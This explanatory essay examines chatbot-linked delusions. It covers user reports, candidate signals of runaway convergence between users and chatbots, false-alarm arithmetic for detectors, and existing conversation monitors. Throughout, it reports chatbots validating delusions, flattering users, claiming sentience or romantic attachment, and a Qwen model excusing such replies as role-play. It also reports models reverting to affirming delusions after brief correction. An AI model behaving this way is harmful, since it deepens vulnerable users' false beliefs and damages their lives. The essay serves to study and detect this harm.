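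The interviewees often developed a complex project or theory together with the chatbot, which strongly validated their ideas. This matches the hyperpersonalized generation that Augustin and colleagues describe, in which the chatbot adds new material to the user's own ideas. Some came to treat the chatbot as an intellectual authority. Several began to believe that it was alive or conscious, and some became attached to it although they had not been looking for a relationship. They also acted on their beliefs by publicizing their work, contacting outsiders or pursuing patents. Some lost sleep or money, or damaged their relationships.

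The interviews suggest that these users' beliefs changed, which the labels alone can't establish. But they don't independently confirm the logs, because many of the people who donated logs were also interviewed. People who have recovered may also describe the chatbot's role differently from how they saw it at the time, especially after joining a group whose members share an explanation for what happened.

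### 185 reports of harm

The Human Line Project has also collected written reports through its website. Chandra and colleagues cite a count of almost 300 cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports from August 2025 to February 2026. Of these, 95 came from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of clinicians coded each report.

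Of the reports, 102 (55.1 percent) clearly described delusions. Of these, 56.9 percent involved grandiose beliefs and 34.3 percent persecutory ones. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102 cases, the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. These reports are a much weaker record of the chatbot's behavior than transcripts, because the people who wrote them may have left out validation that occurred.

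The reports bear on whether chatbots mostly affect people who are already mentally ill. Among people reporting on themselves, 54.7 percent mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but only 8.4 percent mentioned a psychotic disorder. The overall figure for any earlier diagnosis, 32.4 percent, is misleadingly low because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about diagnoses, and only 8.9 percent of their reports mentioned one.

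In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the reported harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April 2025 ChatGPT gained a memory of earlier conversations and OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. A rise in delusions after these changes would suggest that chatbots do more than supply the content of delusions that would have developed anyway. But the dates could also cluster in this period because the number of users was growing and because the form went online in August 2025, when people best remembered harm from the preceding months.

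## Can any measure separate rapport from runaway convergence?

Everyone who donated logs to the Stanford studies had already been harmed, so there was no need to determine whether the conversations were healthy. Anyone monitoring ordinary conversations has to make that judgment, and can't make it by measuring how similar the user and chatbot have become. A workable definition is that rapport is healthy if the user remains as able as before to change their mind, and to stop talking to the chatbot, for reasons that come from outside the conversation.

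This definition does not depend on how far the user has moved. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory because a chatbot offered good evidence has converged on the chatbot, perhaps permanently, but the rapport is still healthy if a new discovery could change their mind again. The definition needs the comparison with "before" because many people hold ordinary political or religious convictions that hardly any evidence would shift, and a chatbot that leaves those unchanged has done no damage.

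Intensity is also a poor criterion. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, point out that a limit based on intensity would require deciding how much emotional support from an AI is too much. They look instead for reliance that is compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, and accept that attachment to a chatbot can be meaningful without undermining well-being. But treating exclusive reliance as a problem also involves a value judgement, since a housebound widower who talks only to a chatbot may be no worse off for it.

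Role-play is harder to judge, because a user who chooses to spend every evening as the consort of a vampire king will produce a transcript full of devotion and impossible claims. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of their 155 transcripts because they consisted only of role-played stories, which don't necessarily reflect the user's real state of mind. But a monitor that exempts all role-play would miss real cases. Mehta and colleagues report that some of the harmful conversations seemed to begin as role-play or fiction and turn into real belief. The exemption can also excuse harmful replies from the chatbot. Moore and colleagues read the written reasoning of a large Qwen model and found that it frequently justified such replies as creative writing or role-play. In one case, the reasoning was that the model shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story the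 user's love made it alive. By the definition above, the test is whether the user can still step out of the story and answer a plain question as they would have before it began.

### What each signal should look like

The table applies the definition to eight candidate signals. Its entries are predictions that researchers have not yet tested on matched groups of healthy and harmful conversations.

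| Signal | Healthy rapport | Runaway convergence | Harmless case that looks like a runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of similarity | Moderate or high | Moderate or high | Almost any chat with a chatbot that copies style |
| Trend over turns | Rises, then levels off | Keeps rising, or stays at an extreme | A beginner learning technical terms |
| Which side moves | Either or both | Both, each because of the other | Two authors building a plot |
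| How long an influence lasts | Briefly for tone, longer for good arguments | Long enough to accumulate | A sound argument that the user remembers |
| Return after a disturbance | An upset fades and a correction lasts | An upset lasts and a correction fades | A low mood with causes outside the chat |
| Range of topics | Follows the user's needs | Narrows to one subject, or one explanation for everything | A doctoral thesis |
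| Response to outside evidence | Both sides revise their views | Both sides explain it away | Rejecting a hoax |
| Wording, tone and opinion | Can move separately | Move together | Two parties who agree for good reasons |

### Why similarity makes a poor alarm

Chatbots match the style of nearly every user. In Chen and colleagues' WildChat sample, GPT-4o's first reply was already far closer to its user's style than to a stranger's, and later replies grew no closer on average. A measure that flags chatbots for sounding like their users would therefore flag even requests for help with a spreadsheet. Rising similarity is no better as a signal, because similarity rose in about half of the sampled conversations.

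Even if similarity is higher in harmful conversations than in harmless ones, it might do little to identify them. Suppose similarity follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and harmful conversations average half a standard deviation higher. A threshold that only 5 percent of harmless conversations exceed would catch about 13 percent of the harmful ones. There may also be no difference at all. Augustin and colleagues, who make linguistic alignment one of the three parts of their amplification spiral, say it remains to be studied whether more alignment makes delusions more likely.

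An average also hides changes from turn to turn. Brandt points out that a chatbot can score high for synchrony overall while its style changes erratically. A chatbot that follows every swing in a user's mood could have the same average as one with a steady manner fairly similar to the user's, but the first is much closer to what runaway convergence requires.

Measures of flattery have a similar weakness. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Steven Adler (2025), who used to lead safety research at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words from Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, using classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released with MIT. According to Futurism, these flagged more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent for affirming his "uniqueness". OpenAI's own tools could therefore have flagged this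 case, but a useful measure must also avoid flagging unharmed users, and these percentages don't show whether the classifiers would. Likewise, all 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study had a chatbot that claimed romantic or strong platonic affinity and misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many unharmed heavy users had chatbots that did the same.

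### Which side moves, and for how long

Knowing which side moves toward the other helps show what caused the convergence, but not whether it is harmful. The participants who gave up conspiracy beliefs moved toward a chatbot instructed not to move. In many harmless conversations, the chatbot does most of the adapting.

A runaway requires influence in both directions, so a monitor would have to estimate both cross-influences, b and c in the linear loop, from a single conversation. If scores on the two sides vary by similar amounts, the standard error of b after n exchanges is very roughly 1/√n. With self-influences of 0.5, the loop is stable when b and c are both 0.4 and runs away when both are 0.6. Reducing the error to 0.1, half the difference between those values, takes about 100 exchanges, and by then a runaway may be well advanced.

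How long an influence lasts looks more useful. For each path of influence, Mehta and colleagues correlated the accumulated influence at one message with its value several messages later. For the chatbot's influence on itself, the correlation was still detectable after 17 of its messages, compared with 10 messages for the user's influence on themselves, 9 for the chatbot's influence on the user and 4 for the user's influence on the chatbot. For about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, their own earlier replies multiplied the odds of endorsing a delusion by at least seven.

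A running total necessarily resembles its own recent values. But the chatbot's total loses half its value every two and a half turns, so this built-in resemblance would fall to about 1 percent after 17 turns. The rest of the resemblance comes from delusional messages arriving in clusters, which a lasting topic can produce as easily as a feedback loop can.

### Return after a disturbance

There is a theoretical reason to watch how quickly a conversation recovers. Take the linear loop with both self-influences at 0.5 and equal cross-influences. The difference between the two sides' scores is multiplied by 0.5 − b with each exchange, and their shared tone by 0.5 + b:

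| Cross-influence in each direction | Difference is multiplied by | Shared tone is multiplied by | Exchanges until half the shared tone has faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 6.6 |
| 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 34 |

In every row the two sides soon sound alike, but recovery takes far longer as the loop approaches 0.5, the point where it runs away. Slow recovery could therefore serve as a warning before runaway begins.

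Slow recovery from an upset would not show that the chatbot was responsible. If 90% of a user's upset carries over from each exchange to the next, it takes 6.6 exchanges to fall by half, even when the chatbot has no effect on the user. Only changing the chatbot's replies would show whether they were prolonging the upset.

The direction of the disturbance also matters. In Ghosh and colleagues' model, strong feedback gives a belief two stable extremes, so a conversation that has settled at the delusional one will return there after a push, and fast recovery is a bad sign. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, found something like this with simulated users and three models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. After being instructed to be honest or assessing their own behavior, the models pushed back on the user's claims, but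 they affirmed them again within a few turns of the user resuming the earlier conversation. They criticized the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them outside the conversation, so they did not lack the knowledge. Luthra suspects that a model's earlier validating replies outweigh a brief correction, which would fit the strong self-influence in Mehta and colleagues' logs. But the tests were small, and most used only Haiku 5.5.

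Recovering a conversation that has gone wrong also seems to differ from behaving well in a new one. In *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2025), Anthropic reports earlier results from its test in which newer models continue real conversations begun by older ones. When users had expressed mental health struggles or thoughts of suicide or self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for Opus 4.1. In the equivalent test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 changed course only 10 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5 percent and Haiku 4.5 37 percent. Yet all three scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy in new simulated conversations.

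The sycophancy figures may overstate the problem, because Anthropic did not select for conversations that contained inappropriate replies, and some may have needed no correction. Haiku 4.5 scored higher because Anthropic had trained it to push back more, which in testing could feel excessive to users. A chatbot that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score for recovery, so the test also needs to measure how often a chatbot disrupts a healthy conversation.

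Persistence and failure to recover are still the most promising signals, because they are closest to what makes runaway convergence harmful. But the evidence for them comes from chatbots' replies and from people already known to have been harmed. Researchers have not shown that slow recovery in week two predicts a delusion, or any other harm, in week six. A chatbot might also recover fully while its user remains as convinced as before.

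### Topics, evidence and combined signals

A researcher can measure narrowing by sorting a user's messages by topic and calculating the effective number of topics, e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p and p is each topic's share of the messages. A user who divides their messages equally among four topics has an effective number of 4. If one topic grows to 85 percent and the others shrink to 5 percent each, the number falls to 1.8.

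A delusion can also narrow someone's thinking while the topics stay varied. Augustin and colleagues write that the man with the Chinese food receipt also switched off a printer he shared with his mother, and she got angry. The chatbot reportedly suggested that her reaction was that of "someone protecting a surveillance asset". A topic count would treat food, printers and family as three separate topics, even though all three had become evidence for one belief.

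Given the definition of healthy rapport, the most direct signal is how the user and chatbot respond to outside evidence. If the woman with the unread report learns that her colleague was in hospital all week, she and the chatbot should both view him more kindly. If they conclude that he is faking illness to avoid her, something has gone wrong. But such evidence may never appear in the transcript. When it does, someone has to judge its quality, because a hoax should not sway a user who is rightly convinced that a vaccine is safe. Poor response to evidence is also typical of delusions unrelated to chatbots, and Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. The signal is therefore better for detecting a harmful state than for identifying its cause.

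Finally, wording, tone and opinion can change independently. In the replay test, GPT-5.4 praised or encouraged many of the users but rarely endorsed their delusions. If warmth rises and agreement doesn't, the chatbot may be offering comfort without reinforcing the belief. If wording converges while warmth and agreement both rise, the conversation fits Augustin and colleagues' idea of converging mechanisms, but it also fits two people who have found that they agree. Requiring several signals at once should reduce false alarms, though by less if the same harmless cases trigger all of them.

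### Rare cases and false alarms

Even a good signal runs into trouble because serious cases are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 percent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Imagine a detector that flags 90 percent of the users who show such signs (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95 percent of everyone else (its specificity). Among 100,000 users, the result would be:

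| | Users with possible signs | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 63 | 4,997 | 5,060 |
| No alarm | 7 | 94,933 | 94,940 |
| Total | 70 | 99,930 | 100,000 |

Only 63 of the 5,060 alarms, about 1.2 percent, would be correct. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. At that scale, the detector would raise about 567,000 correct alarms and 45 million false ones every week. Spending one minute on each alarm would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers.

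Specificity would have to be about 99.94 percent for half of the alarms to be right. That would be hard to confirm, because experts disagree about what a conversation shows. Clinicians rating whether ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations were desirable agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Repeating the test helps if its errors are independent. In that case, applying a second detector of the same quality only to flagged users would raise the share of correct alarms to 18 percent. A third would raise it to 80 percent, but the three together would miss 19 of the 70 real cases. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A novelist whose main character hears voices would set off all three detectors, and would set them off again if retested a week later.

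The 0.07 percent figure is also uncertain because it depends on OpenAI's own detection methods. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates significantly, and that catching a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false positives. If one in ten of the people included in that figure were in a feedback loop, only about one alarm in 800 would identify a loop.

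The harm done by a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. Eighty unnecessary interventions for each useful one may be acceptable if the chatbot only becomes a little slower to agree or suggests a break, but they are not if the company restricts accounts or calls relatives. Nguyen and colleagues recommend graduated interventions, triggered by recurring patterns instead of isolated signs. Mehta and colleagues warn that their labelling method is unfit for diagnosis, clinical triage, population screening or automated enforcement, partly because it may misread religious, figurative or joking statements.

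### Monitors already in use

Companies already monitor conversations, mainly for more acute dangers. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that looks for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide or self-harm, and shows a banner with sources of help. The company has published how often Claude responds appropriately in tests, but its description of the classifier includes no accuracy figures.

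OpenAI's system comes closer to following a conversation over time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT to notice risks that emerge gradually. It also describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation to later ones for a limited period. In tests that imitated long, high-risk conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI did not report how often the system misses a real case or reacts to a harmless one, and the work does not cover delusions.

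Researchers have published fuller figures for monitors they have built but not reported deploying. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft detector for eight behaviors in chatbots' replies, such as claiming to be conscious or promising always to agree with the user. A classifier that needs little compute screens every reply, and a language model then judges only the suspicious ones. On a test set labelled by people, 86 percent of the detector's positive results were correct, and it found 76 percent of the cases (both averaged over the eight behaviors). The researchers deliberately included many examples of the behaviors, so the 86 percent figure would probably be lower in ordinary traffic. In the harmful conversations from Moore and colleagues' replay test, the behaviors tended to occur together and persist from one reply to the next.

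The detector is not designed to measure harm, which depends on circumstances that a transcript may not contain. It also doesn't measure the user's behavior, so it can't detect mutual influence. Endorsing a delusion is not one of the eight behaviors it covers.

Nguyen and colleagues studied users' behavior in 114 conversations from Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behavior relevant to overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support, in 63.2 percent of the conversations, and signs of harm in 10.5 percent. Open models detected 12 of the 14 behaviors satisfactorily in at least one set-up. But a monitor that treated any such behavior as a warning of harm would flag 72 conversations, of which at most 12, or 17 percent, contained signs of harm.

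*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes a monitor that checks both the user's and the chatbot's messages. After every message, Claude Opus 4.1 rereads the whole conversation several times and judges whether it has become parasocial, meaning that the user treats the chatbot as a partner in a relationship it can't reciprocate. The paper reports only a small feasibility study, and rereading everything after each message would take a lot of computation in a conversation of 5,000 messages.

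### A study that could test the signals

To test whether any signal works, researchers would need long conversations from people who came to harm and from similar people who didn't. Augustin and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many intensive users are unaffected. The two groups should match in hours of use, chatbot model, memory settings, subject matter and psychiatric history. Otherwise a signal might only detect use of GPT-4o or an interest in physics. The comparison group should include role-players and people who changed their minds for good reasons, because they are the most likely to set off false alarms.

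A first version of the study could compare the existing donated logs with those of matched volunteers. A better one would recruit heavy users before anything had gone wrong, follow them for several months, and ask them to donate their complete histories, including replies they had regenerated or edited away.

Researchers should measure outcomes outside the chat. Nguyen and colleagues looked for both overreliance and harm in the same transcripts, so someone who loses a job but never tells the chatbot counts as unharmed. An interviewer who hasn't seen the conversations could measure how firmly participants hold unusual beliefs and how they respond to contrary evidence. Researchers could separately record sleep, work and contact with friends, and ask a relative for an account if the participant agrees.

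Observation alone would not establish cause, so the study should also randomize small changes to the chatbot. On randomly chosen days, participants might get a one-day pause, a new conversation without stored memory, or a model that disagrees more readily. Researchers would then compare each participant's beliefs and mood in the days after a change with those after ordinary days. If the chatbot is sustaining a belief, the belief should weaken more after these changes than after ordinary days. All of the changes are meant to reduce the risk of delusions.

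Such changes could still hurt people. When the companion app Soulmate was about to shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Pauses should therefore be short and announced in general terms beforehand, and distress during a pause should not by itself count as evidence of runaway convergence. Participants would have to consent while well, knowing that the chatbot might change without notice. Someone who later became deluded might no longer be able to consent, and might see an interruption as proof of persecution. The study would need a clinician on call, rules for stopping, and a contact whom each participant had named in advance.

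The study would also have to be large. With 100 harmed users, researchers could estimate a sensitivity of 90 percent to within about 6 points. Specificity is harder to estimate because false alarms would be rare. At 99.94 percent specificity, 10,000 unharmed users would produce only about 6 false alarms, and the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third of that to twice as high. The researchers should fix the alarm threshold in advance and test it on new people and newer models, because a chatbot's influence on itself changes from one model to the next. They should also check whether the signal predicts harm any better than the number of hours each person spends talking to the chatbot.
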